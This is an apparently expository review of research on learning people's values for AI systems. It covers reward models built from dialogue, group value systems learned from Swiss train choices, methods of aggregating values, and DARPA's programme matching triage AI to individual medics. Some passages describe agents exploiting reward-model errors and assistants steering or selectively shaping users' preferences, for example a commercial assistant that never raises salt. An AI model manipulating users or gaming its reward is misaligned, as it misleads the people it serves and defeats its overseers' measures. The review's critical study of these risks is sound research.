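The dialogue helped in both studies, though the evidence from nine people is thin. On respect, it also beat the networks, using only four explained examples per person. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people relied on the same set, so a network trained on all 630 labels did no better than chance. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, and there the networks easily beat the dialogue, even when they learned from everyone at once. Networks that had to learn from pictures of the scenarios still beat it, scoring 67 percent for individuals and 77 percent for the group.

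Blair and colleagues stress how few examples their method needs, but it takes more of people's time than labelling does. The dialogue about driving took 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 cases took 12. At that rate, 30 labels would take about seven minutes and give a more accurate model than the dialogue did. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes, compared with about eight for 30 labels, but it gave better results. People may have labelled faster because the dialogue had given them practice, so the real gap in time could be smaller.

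The researchers didn't train any agents with these rewards. A reward model that is wrong about a third of the time could work poorly for training, because an agent that maximises the model's score may learn to exploit its mistakes. The two versions of the paper name GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 as the language model. Both are now very old, so a current model might well do better with the same conversations.

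### Questions that change the answers

In interviews after the first study, several participants said the program's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Someone who had thought only about the borders between orchards might start to care about litter once the program mentioned it. It is hard to say whether the suggestion revealed something that was already part of that person's idea of respect or added to it.

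Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this problem affects every attempt to measure what people want. They draw on decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how they were asked. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. If people form preferences partly by answering questions, then asking influences them, and an agent that talks to its user every day has many chances to do so.

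The accuracy figures can't show whether the orchard program uncovered views or created them, because every participant labelled the test clips after the dialogue. If the program brings up litter, a participant who had never considered it might start to take it into account when labelling. The full reward model includes that conversation, so it will predict her later labels better than a model without it. Accuracy would improve by the same amount if the program had simply persuaded her that litter matters.

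Once an agent can change what its user wants, its designer also has to decide which of the user's preferences count. The man on the sofa might resent a pushy agent now and thank it in a year. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Carroll and colleagues, who considered a rule that allows only policies at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the user might have. The rule is safe but nearly useless, because the agent can always satisfy it by doing nothing, and often will.

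A good reply to the objection is that people's first answers aren't necessarily their truest ones. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them. A person who has considered only one feature of respect may give a quick answer that she would reject after seeing two more clips. An agent that acted on that answer would be obeying her words and ignoring what she cares about. Blair and colleagues also point out that the dialogue improved accuracy in the driving study, where only one of the nine participants reconsidered the first cases. This suggests that the dialogue also helped people explain views they already held, though some of the nine said they had taken up new considerations along the way.

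### Telling reflection from steering

If influence is unavoidable, designers need a way to tell the acceptable kind from the rest. Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the system shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
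- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

No single condition is enough. A person looking back judges by her current preferences, so a system that had completely won her over would easily pass the second test. The third test is meant to catch this, but the published formula needs work. It measures the gap between what she wants with the system and what she would have wanted without it, and limits both the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose a single conversation about salt permanently raises the weight that the woman who likes beef stew gives to health from 0.40 to 0.45. The gap is 0.05 every week, which adds up to 2.6 over a year and 5.2 over two. A fixed limit on the sum would therefore, over a long enough period, forbid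 even one useful conversation with a lasting effect. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on the gap at any time as a cap on the speed of change, but a gap just below that limit could open in one evening.

The framework is meant as a starting point. Others still have to choose the limits and estimate what a person would have wanted without the system. That estimate is the hardest part, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant.

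Researchers can observe groups, however. In the orchard study, they could have shown half of the participants the suggestion about litter and the rest a different suggestion. If both groups had then judged the clips in much the same way, the suggestions would probably have helped people reach views they could have reached another way. If each group had come to care about whatever the program mentioned, the program would have been supplying the content of their views. A follow-up some weeks later, without the program, would show whether the new views lasted. It would need a comparison group that had never used the program, since people's answers about kidney patients shifted between sessions even when nobody was trying to influence them.

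Supplying content can be acceptable if the information is true and the user can see where it came from and reject it. A doctor who tells the woman what salt does to her blood pressure may change what she wants for dinner, and she would have good reason to be grateful. An assistant could list its own suggestions next to the definition it has recorded and let her strike out any she doesn't agree with.

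This would help less if the assistant had something to sell. A restaurant chain's assistant might often ask whether she had considered how convenient delivery is, but never ask about salt. Each question would be reasonable, and she couldn't strike out a suggestion the assistant never made. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to check conversations with many users for missing questions.

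## Learning the value systems of groups from their choices

Some decisions have to be made for many people at once, such as when a railway draws up one timetable or a council has money for either a ramp or a playground. A system that supports these decisions can't talk to each person and keep a separate record for them, as a support agent can with its users. It needs a measure of how far each option promotes each value, such as how comfortable each train is, and it needs to know how much weight each person or group gives to each value.

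The weights people give to values can be compared only if everyone measures those values in the same way. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) describe two people who both put security first. One wants more people to own guns for self-protection, and the other wants strict gun control. If a program averages their views, security still ranks first, but with a meaning that neither of them accepts.

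The weights, by contrast, need to stay separate. Suppose a club is planning a day trip for its members. Half are students, who give cost a weight of 0.8 and comfort and emissions 0.1 each. The other half are pensioners, who give comfort 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Averaging the two sets gives 0.45 for cost, 0.45 for comfort and 0.1 for emissions. (In the table, a high score for cost or emissions means cheap or clean.)

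| Route | Cost | Comfort | Emissions | Students' total | Pensioners' total | Total with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 5.65 |
| Train | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Taxi | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 5.05 |

The averaged weights select the train, which is neither group's first choice. The train is a reasonable compromise for an outing that everyone takes together. But a journey planner that had learned only the averaged weights would also recommend the train to every member travelling alone, though each student would prefer the coach and each pensioner the taxi.

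### A formal model of a society's values

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that learns the measures and the weights from people's choices while sorting them into groups.

For each value v, a function A_v(e) gives a number for how far option e promotes v. The numbers only have to put the options in the right order, so that a more comfortable train gets a higher number for comfort. Everyone shares these functions. The value system of a group is a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and the group's score for an option is the weighted sum of its A_v(e). The data are comparisons between two options. Some record which option better promotes a particular value, and others record which one a person would choose. Three quantities between 0 and 1 describe how good a model is:

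- **Coherence** is the share of the value comparisons that the measures get right.
- **Representativeness** is the share of each person's choices that the weights of their group reproduce, averaged over everyone.
- **Conciseness** is the share of comparisons on which two groups' weights point to different choices, taken for the two groups that are most alike.

Giving every person a separate group would maximise representativeness, but it wouldn't summarise anything. The method therefore looks for the grouping with the highest value of

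conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

and considers only measures with the highest coherence it can reach. Suppose two groups disagree on 40 percent of comparisons and their weights reproduce 80 percent of choices. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If a third group raises representativeness to 85 percent but closely resembles one of the others, disagreeing with it on only 20 percent of comparisons, the ratio falls to 0.2 / 0.15, or about 1.3. By this standard, the third group isn't worth having.

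### Learning measures, weights and groups together

The program works as follows:

1. It starts with random measures, in the form of small neural networks, and random weights for each group, up to a maximum number of groups that the researchers set.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce that person's choices.
3. It adjusts the weights and measures to fit the choices better and to push the two most similar groups apart. Like the kidney study, it uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into probabilities of choice.
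4. It penalises measures that get value comparisons wrong, and increases the penalty while coherence is below the best level reached so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. Because this process can settle on a poor grouping, the program keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes adds or removes a group at random.

Learning the measures first and the weights afterwards can fail, as an example from the paper, adapted here to trains, shows. A passenger likes a fast train best, a cheap train second, and a train that is in between on both speed and price least. The fast train scores 1 for speed and 0 for price, and the cheap train scores 0 and 1. If the in-between train scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for price reproduce the passenger's ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for price, no weights reproduce the ranking. Speed must have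 the larger weight for the fast train to outscore the cheap one, but then the in-between train outscores the cheap one too. Both sets of measures order the trains correctly on each value, so only the passenger's choices can show which set fits.

Earlier methods for combining value systems needed much more information about each person. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) start with each person's ranking of the values and a table of how every option bears on every value. They applied this method to 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had considered six energy policies. With five values, each table had 30 entries, which researchers estimated from how the residents divided 100 points among the policies and the reasons they wrote. Building such tables is feasible for six policies but not for every journey on a railway network. A measure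 learned from features such as price and travel time can also score a new route.

### Three groups of Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28 percent of cases where neither route was better on both, the program determined which was more comfortable.

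With three groups, the results averaged over ten runs were:

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The two most similar groups disagreed on about 43 percent of comparisons, according to the paper's table of results (its text gives 46 percent). The researchers, not the program, chose to divide the passengers into three groups. The program always used as many groups as it was allowed, up to twelve, and its own ratio was highest with two. The researchers preferred three because two groups reproduced barely more choices than one.

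The best evidence that the groups are real comes from information the program was not given. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group, compared with 9 percent of all passengers. Shoppers made up 16 percent of the cost group, compared with 8 percent overall, but that group had only 38 people, so the difference is about six shoppers instead of an expected three.

The researchers also tried several simpler or less restricted methods:

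| Method | Choices reproduced | Value comparisons reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 84.5% | 100% |
| One group | 80.7% | 100% |
| One group, with measures learned first and then fixed | 75.0% | 100% |
| One group, without the increasing penalty | 89.5% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
| One scoring function for everyone, with no named values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

Going from one group to three adds 3.8 percentage points, or about 130 choices out of 3,492. Some of this gain is automatic, because the program puts each person in whichever group fits best. The figures also seem to be based on the same choices the program learned from, since the paper mentions no separate test set.

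The last row raises doubts about grouping. A single scoring function for all 388 passengers reproduced nearly every choice once it was no longer limited to three named values. If it did as well on new choices, that would mean passengers mostly agree, and that a weighted sum of three values is too crude to describe what they agree on. But the function is a neural network and may have memorised the answers, since each passenger judged different pairs of routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's real standards are more complex than their model, and accept lower accuracy to get weights that a person can read.

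A later paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on unseen comparisons. It simulated firefighters who weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and drivers who weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The 2025 method reproduced 91.5 percent of the firefighters' unseen choices and 77.1 percent of the drivers'. A new version, which keeps collecting the simulated people's comparisons of candidate courses of action, reached 96.8 and 90.8 percent. But it found only four to six groups of drivers, although the researchers had created fourteen value systems. The researchers also designed the simulated people to choose by weighted sums, which real passengers may not do.

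### Different values behind the same choices

When the program had to describe all 388 passengers with one value system, it gave comfort a weight of 0.99, which implausibly suggests that Swiss passengers care about almost nothing else. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program exploited the 28 percent of cases in which it could decide which route was more comfortable. It could have labeled the cheaper or faster route "comfortable" whenever this helped to explain a choice. If so, the comfort weight includes some concern for price and speed, and the same may be true of the group of 262. Without the increasing penalty, the same choices produced weights of 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort.

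This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether the data can single out one explanation. Part of the problem is purely mathematical. Suppose a passenger gives equal weight to cost and comfort. If a programmer multiplies every cost score by three, weights of 0.25 on cost and 0.75 on comfort lead to exactly the same choices, and the new cost scores still put every route in the right order. A cost weight of 0.25 therefore means little on its own. Comparing the cost weights of two groups is meaningful if they share the same measures, which is another reason to insist on shared measures.

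Even if everyone agrees on the scales, the same choice can reflect different values, as with the order of stew. One passenger avoids changing trains because she likes to read undisturbed, and another because he is afraid of missing his connection. Researchers may never be able to tell them apart from nine choices between ordinary routes. If the railway promised to hold connecting trains, he might accept a change, but she still wouldn't. Researchers could include such a promise in some of the routes they offer, but they would first have to consider that a passenger might be afraid of missing a connection.

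This is harder to do from people's behaviour than from their comparisons of options. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the measures from comparisons and then infers a person's weights from their behaviour. The method assumes that the person acts in the best way according to those weights, so someone who takes the slow train out of habit would seem to place little value on time.

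### Who names the values

The Swiss model reproduced all the value comparisons, which the researchers had generated from the routes' features using the same rule for everyone. The perfect score therefore shows that the network learned the researchers' definition of comfort. It isn't evidence that passengers agree on what comfort is, because no passenger said whether a shorter headway makes a journey more comfortable.

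The designers also chose the list of values. Emissions weren't among the recorded features, so a passenger who cared about them would still have ended up in the comfort, time or cost group. In the Dutch energy study, the designers read the residents' written reasons and picked the five values mentioned most: cost-effectiveness, protecting nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. This gives people more say, but a value that matters greatly to a few of them can still be left out.

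*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares starting from a fixed ethical framework with learning values from data on behaviour. It favours the framework because it is more transparent, and warns that learning from behaviour can reproduce biases in the data. The Swiss study combines the two approaches by fixing the values in advance and learning their weights from choices. That seems sensible as long as the people concerned can object to the list of values.

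When people disagree about what a value means, Abia and colleagues suggest splitting it. "Public security" and "private security" could replace "security" in the argument about guns, and each side could then give a high weight to the one it has in mind. They also suggest leaving a value out of the consensus if people interpret it too differently. This avoids a meaningless average, but it could remove the values that people most need to argue about.

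### Averaging, compromising or serving each group

Once a system has found the groups, the easiest option is to serve each one separately where it can. A journey planner can recommend the coach to students and the taxi to pensioners without either group losing out. The 2026 method learns a separate way of acting for each group. In some runs, two groups had different weights but the same best course of action, so there was no practical conflict to resolve. A system that serves groups separately will still make mistakes about individuals. The weights of the time group failed to reproduce about one choice in five, so a planner should let passengers overrule it.

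A timetable or a public budget has to be the same for everyone. In the example of the club's outing, if three quarters of the members are students, averaging the two groups' weights in proportion to their size gives the coach a score of 6.9 and the train 6.3. The club therefore books the coach, which the pensioners score at 3.2. If the club instead picks the route with the best score for its less satisfied group, it takes the train, however many members each group has.

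Lera-Leri and colleagues treat this choice as a dial. They look for the consensus that minimises

Σ (weight of person) × |person's view − consensus|^p

When p is 1, the consensus is the median and outliers hardly affect it. When p is 2, it is the mean. As p grows, the largest disagreements count for more, until only the most extreme views matter.

They applied this to survey data from 34 European countries, comparing religiosity with permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, the preference for religiosity was 0.44 when p was 1, so permissiveness was preferred. When p was 3, the preference for religiosity rose to 0.52, making it the preferred value. At the egalitarian extreme it was 0.58, exactly halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. The other 32 countries, including Germany and France, did not affect that result.

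Extreme settings can also produce a useless consensus. In the Dutch study, the egalitarian setting ranked all five values equally. When p was 1, the combined table showed no value as relevant to any policy, because no value had majority support for any of them. The mean was more informative, showing, for instance, that 45 percent of residents connected leadership with the option of putting the municipality in charge.

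Abia and colleagues advise using a high p for projects such as replacing steps with ramps, which matter enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, and a low p when the population largely agrees. They add that an organiser might also choose a low p to limit the influence of a small group intent on wrecking the process. This would limit the influence of any other small group too, so whoever sets p is making a political decision and should have to defend it as such.

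*Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) avoids choosing weights by giving each option a range of scores, from the lowest to the highest that any permitted set of weights would produce. If every set of weights is permitted, the coach ranges from 2 to 9, the taxi from 1 to 9 and the train from 6 to 9, so the train looks best. But these ranges don't reflect what the members care about or how many members there are. Somebody still has to supply the scores for cost, comfort and emissions.

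Members could discuss the trip. Abia and colleagues point out that discussion can reveal arguments that no formula would include and lead people to compromise voluntarily. But it is slow, and a few outspoken members may dominate it.

### Groups of people or kinds of trip

The strongest objection to this approach is that value systems may change before a program can learn them. Tzeng and Dignum argue that the importance of a value changes with context and over time, and that people later make up for short-term compromises. A program that analyzes each choice separately would miss this.

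The Swiss results are open to the same doubt. The same person may take the fastest train on a business trip, when her employer buys the ticket, and the cheapest one to go shopping. The survey recorded only one trip purpose for each person, so researchers can't tell from it whether the time group consists of people who value speed or people who happened to be on business trips. If the purpose of the trip explains the difference, a journey planner should ask travellers the purpose of each trip instead of assigning them to a group.

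Fixed groups could also reinforce themselves. Tzeng and Dignum stress that behaviour both expresses and shapes values. If a planner shows mainly comfortable trains to passengers in the comfort group, it will rarely record them choosing a cheap one, and they may get used to paying more.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and suggest that future versions could give a person different value systems under different conditions. This would need far more than nine choices per person. Tzeng and Dignum want systems that reason about values over long periods and negotiate when they conflict, but they propose a research programme and have no working method to compare with the clusters. Researchers could start with a modest experiment, asking the same passengers to choose routes for a business trip and for a shopping trip and counting how many change groups.

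## Triage systems matched to individual medics

Medics at a disaster have seconds to decide whom to treat first, and may want to hand some of those decisions over to an AI system entirely. In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, matches AI systems to individual medics rather than to groups. Its researchers measure how one medic makes hard choices and set an AI system to choose in the same way. They hypothesise that the medic will trust this system more, and delegate to it more readily, than one that chooses differently.

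### Decisions on which experts disagree

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which launched the programme, defines a decision as difficult if trusted people disagree about it, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values complicate it. Developers can't train a system for such decisions in the usual way, because they would have to mark one expert's answer as correct and another's as wrong.

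DARPA borrowed an approach from medical imaging to address this problem. Radiologists often disagree slightly about where an organ's edge lies, so researchers accept a program's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA planned to record the range of trusted medics' answers to the same triage scenarios and compare an algorithm's answers with it. Other triage professionals would then compare the decisions of a matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human, without knowing which was which, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

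*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Turek, who managed the programme, says it focuses on human characteristics that developers could build into an algorithm, such as tolerance for risk, readiness to follow rules, and values, whereas the usual focus is on technical performance, such as error rates.

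DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the organisations that share the work. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy and bring in legal and ethical advisers. An advantage of this arrangement is that the companies building the algorithms don't evaluate them.

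A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how a person makes hard choices, such as the priority a medic gives to the number of lives saved. A medic who scores high on this attribute may treat several moderately wounded soldiers before one who is close to death, while one who scores low may do the opposite. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured such attributes by giving people short scenarios, each with a choice meant to bring out one attribute.

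They record the spread of a person's answers as well as the average, because a medic who always takes the middle course can have the same average as one who swings between extremes. They then compare the distribution of the person's answers with the AI's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The more the distributions overlap, the higher the alignment score.

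### Prompting a model to share a medic's leanings

The first published method relied on instructions in plain English. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested it on 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Each scenario offers choices labelled as high or low on one of six attributes:

| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do | Scenarios |
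|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Stick to the rules, even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat everyone alike, whatever their identity, group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer options with a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who have behaved well or aren't to blame for their injuries | 12 |
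| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even if this means withholding care from some | 21 |

For example, to match a model to a medic who scores low on fairness, the researchers gave the model a definition of fairness and a description of how someone with a low score behaves. This worked only moderately well, so they added a voting procedure called weighted self-consistency. The model answers five times with the intended instructions, and each answer adds a vote to the chosen option. It also answers five times with the opposite instructions, and each of those answers subtracts a vote from the chosen option.

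Suppose a model meant to be low on fairness has to choose whether to treat a friend or a more badly wounded stranger. With low-fairness instructions, it picks the stranger three times and the friend twice, so a majority vote would choose the stranger. With high-fairness instructions, it picks the stranger all five times. The system subtracts the high-fairness counts from the low-fairness counts, which gives the stranger 3 − 5 = −2 and the friend 2 − 0 = 2, so it chooses the friend. The subtraction removes the model's general preference for the stranger and leaves the effect of the instructions.

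Hu and colleagues scored each model on how often it picked the right option for high targets and for low ones. They combined the two figures into an F1 score, a type of average (the harmonic mean) that is low if either figure is low. A model that always chose the fair option would get 100 percent on high fairness, 0 percent on low fairness, and an F1 score of 0.

| Model | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions and voting |
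|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

Falcon hardly improved. For Llama 2 13B, the gain from voting came entirely from the negative votes, since asking it five times with only the intended instructions was no better than asking once. All four models are long superseded, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

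The labels are a more lasting problem. In one scenario, six casualties reach a field hospital staffed by a medic and an inexperienced assistant. The two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or they can split the casualties evenly, giving the medic's three a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. Hu and colleagues label the split risk-averse.

That is correct if risk means uncertainty about the number of survivors. If "moderate" is 50 percent, "high" 90 percent and "low" 10 percent, both options save three people on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.2 people when the two work together and 0.7 when they split up. But someone thinking about the patients one by one could reasonably call it more cautious to give everybody an even chance, even though the labels were supposed to be obvious to people.

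Llama 2 13B picked the split when told to be risk-averse, but gave a different reason: treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate. Like other explanations written by language models, this one may not reflect what determined the choice. When several answers agree, the system also shows the reasoning from only one, picked at random.

### Rating the options and choosing the nearest

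In the second method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the language model rates every option on every attribute from 0 to 1 instead of making the decision itself. For each attribute, the model receives a definition and five similar examples with their correct ratings, and it has to write a reason before giving a number. A short calculation then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the user's own scores.

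Suppose a medic reaches a crashed truck. The driver, who belongs to the medic's unit, caused the crash by speeding. A soldier from another unit cut himself badly while pulling the driver out, and both men now need treatment equally urgently. Two attributes are relevant. Merit focus is the tendency to put patients first if they aren't to blame for the situation, and affiliation focus is the tendency to favour one's own unit. The distance between an option and a medic is

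√((merit rating − medic's merit score)² + (affiliation rating − medic's affiliation score)²)

With invented ratings, the calculation for two medics looks like this:

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from Kim (merit 0.8, affiliation 0.3) | Distance from Lee (merit 0.4, affiliation 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Treat the rescuer first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

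A system matched to Kim treats the rescuer first, and one matched to Lee treats the driver first. The ratings are the same for both medics, so the model needs to produce them only once, and a medic who disagrees with the result can check which rating led to it. The method is slower than giving the model simple instructions because it needs longer prompts and a separate prompt for each attribute.

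Choosing the nearest option can also turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. Suppose a third medic has an affiliation score of 0.6 because she favoured her own unit in six of ten close cases, and the system uses no other attribute. Treating the driver is 0.3 from her score and treating the rescuer is 0.5 from it, so the system favours her unit every time. The single ranking of kidney patients had the same effect on a divided public. A score of 0.5 produces a tie, and Adams and colleagues left ties out of their results.

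They tested the method on two sets of chatbot replies, neither of which involves triage. One has replies to moral questions from Reddit, labelled for six concerns such as care and authority. The other has pairs of replies rated on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The table shows how often each method picked the reply closest to a target profile.

| Replies | Model | Instructions only | Ratings and distance |
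|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Rated qualities | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Rated qualities | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Guessing between two replies would be right half the time, so even the best result is far from reliable. When the target was low on every attribute, a model following instructions tended to drift back towards the virtuous or helpful reply. The ratings and distance calculation largely prevented this bias. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using the same approach for triage in the programme's first phase, where it outperformed unmatched models.

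*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) later tested other methods on the original triage scenarios. It compared four newer instruction-following language models with Kaleido, a model other researchers had trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value. The larger version of Kaleido was right 82.6 percent of the time. The four newer models scored between 65.7 and 75.3 percent, and the one with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 7 billion.

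*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found frequent errors in the 62 scenarios, so it revised them and expanded the set to 200. Its system has a language model list the relevant facts about each option, weight them, discard the minor ones and add up the rest. With GPT-4o, the system reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent for a majority vote among the model's answers. Accuracy was 90.5 percent for high targets but only 68 percent for low ones. Models seem hard to steer toward some low targets, such as low fairness, and it isn't obvious that developers should want to change this.

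### Early tests of trust

A system that matches a medic well may still not earn the medic's trust. For the programme's first proper test of this, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They measured two attributes: the priority given to saving the most lives, and the priority given to patients who would have a good quality of life afterwards. The participants then judged the decisions of anonymous decision-makers. Alignment scores didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute.

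The researchers blamed the measurements, with some justification. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 choices per scenario, but they had used only about 12 for each attribute. They had also left participants unsure how badly hurt the casualties were. In the next study, they added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries but cut the number of choices to six. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life.

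They then rescored the same answers with a new method that estimates a person's profile by comparing their choices with those of a larger reference group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The method may well be better, but researchers who change a measure after seeing a disappointing result need to confirm the improvement on new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler measure in a pilot with 263 civilians, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. They asked participants to choose between casualties, then showed them a decision-maker who had made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched. The correlation between matching and trust was 0.22 among participants recruited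 through Mechanical Turk and 0.15 among those from Reddit.

Some participants also saw explanations. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. Their published estimates weakly suggest the opposite, since removing explanations lowered trust more among people who disagreed, but none of the effects of explanations was statistically significant. The study supports the claim about matching but does not establish whether explanations also help.

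### The study of 64 military participants

The best evidence so far comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated conference slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. MHSRS's *Breakout Sessions* (2026), the timetable of a US military health research symposium, lists the talk for 5 August 2026. The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64.

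The study measured four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, the priority participants gave to their own safety during triage, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. Each participant then saw decisions by three kinds of AI system: an aligned one set to a profile close to the participant's own, a misaligned one set to a distant profile, and a baseline with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

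Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems matched participants on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Both correlations are statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust, about the same as among the civilians from Mechanical Turk. But when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

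The two results are compatible, because some people give higher ratings than others whatever they are rating. Suppose every medic trusts the aligned system half a point more than the baseline, but the medics' general levels of trust have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between alignment and trust would be only about 0.24, even though every medic preferred the aligned system. The choices are therefore better evidence that medics notice and like a match, and the ratings are better evidence of how much it matters to them compared with everything else.

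The 85 percent also equals the goal for the programme's second phase. Kitware's account of the first phase describes this goal as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a far greater achievement, because people forced to choose between two systems cannot keep the decision or give it to a colleague. DARPA's original plan included a human professional for comparison, but the slides report no such comparison.

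The attributes also predicted what people did in virtual reality, where they could move around a simulated disaster and act more freely. McVay and colleagues report effects on the order participants treated casualties in, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties by urgency, how close they stayed, and how they responded to threats. This matters because people don't always act as they say they would in a written scenario. The slides don't give the size of these effects, so it's unclear from them whether an hour of written questions is enough to predict a medic's behaviour in an emergency.

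### The British trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with the programme's methods and equipment in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, lists four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, and the priorities given to patients' quality and quantity of life. Researchers measured these in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose attributes matched or didn't match their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

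Keeping this secret helped because participants' attitudes toward machines could otherwise have hidden the effect of matching. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to a machine. But the secrecy means the trials can measure only how far people trust a medic who decides as they do. A medic using the system in the field will know what it is, so researchers would need to test another group, informed from the start, to find out whether the effect persists.

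Dstl's announcement gives no results, and none seem to have appeared since. Dstl says the analysis will inform its research on how people and AI work together.

### Liking a decision and getting a good one

Even a strong link between matching and trust wouldn't show that medics are right to trust a matched system, because people tend to approve of choices they would have made themselves, even mistaken ones. DARPA (2024) said it aimed for AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The experiments measure that willingness. Herrmann and colleagues argue in their theory of delegation that whether such trust is foolish also depends on other things, such as how accurate the system's beliefs are.

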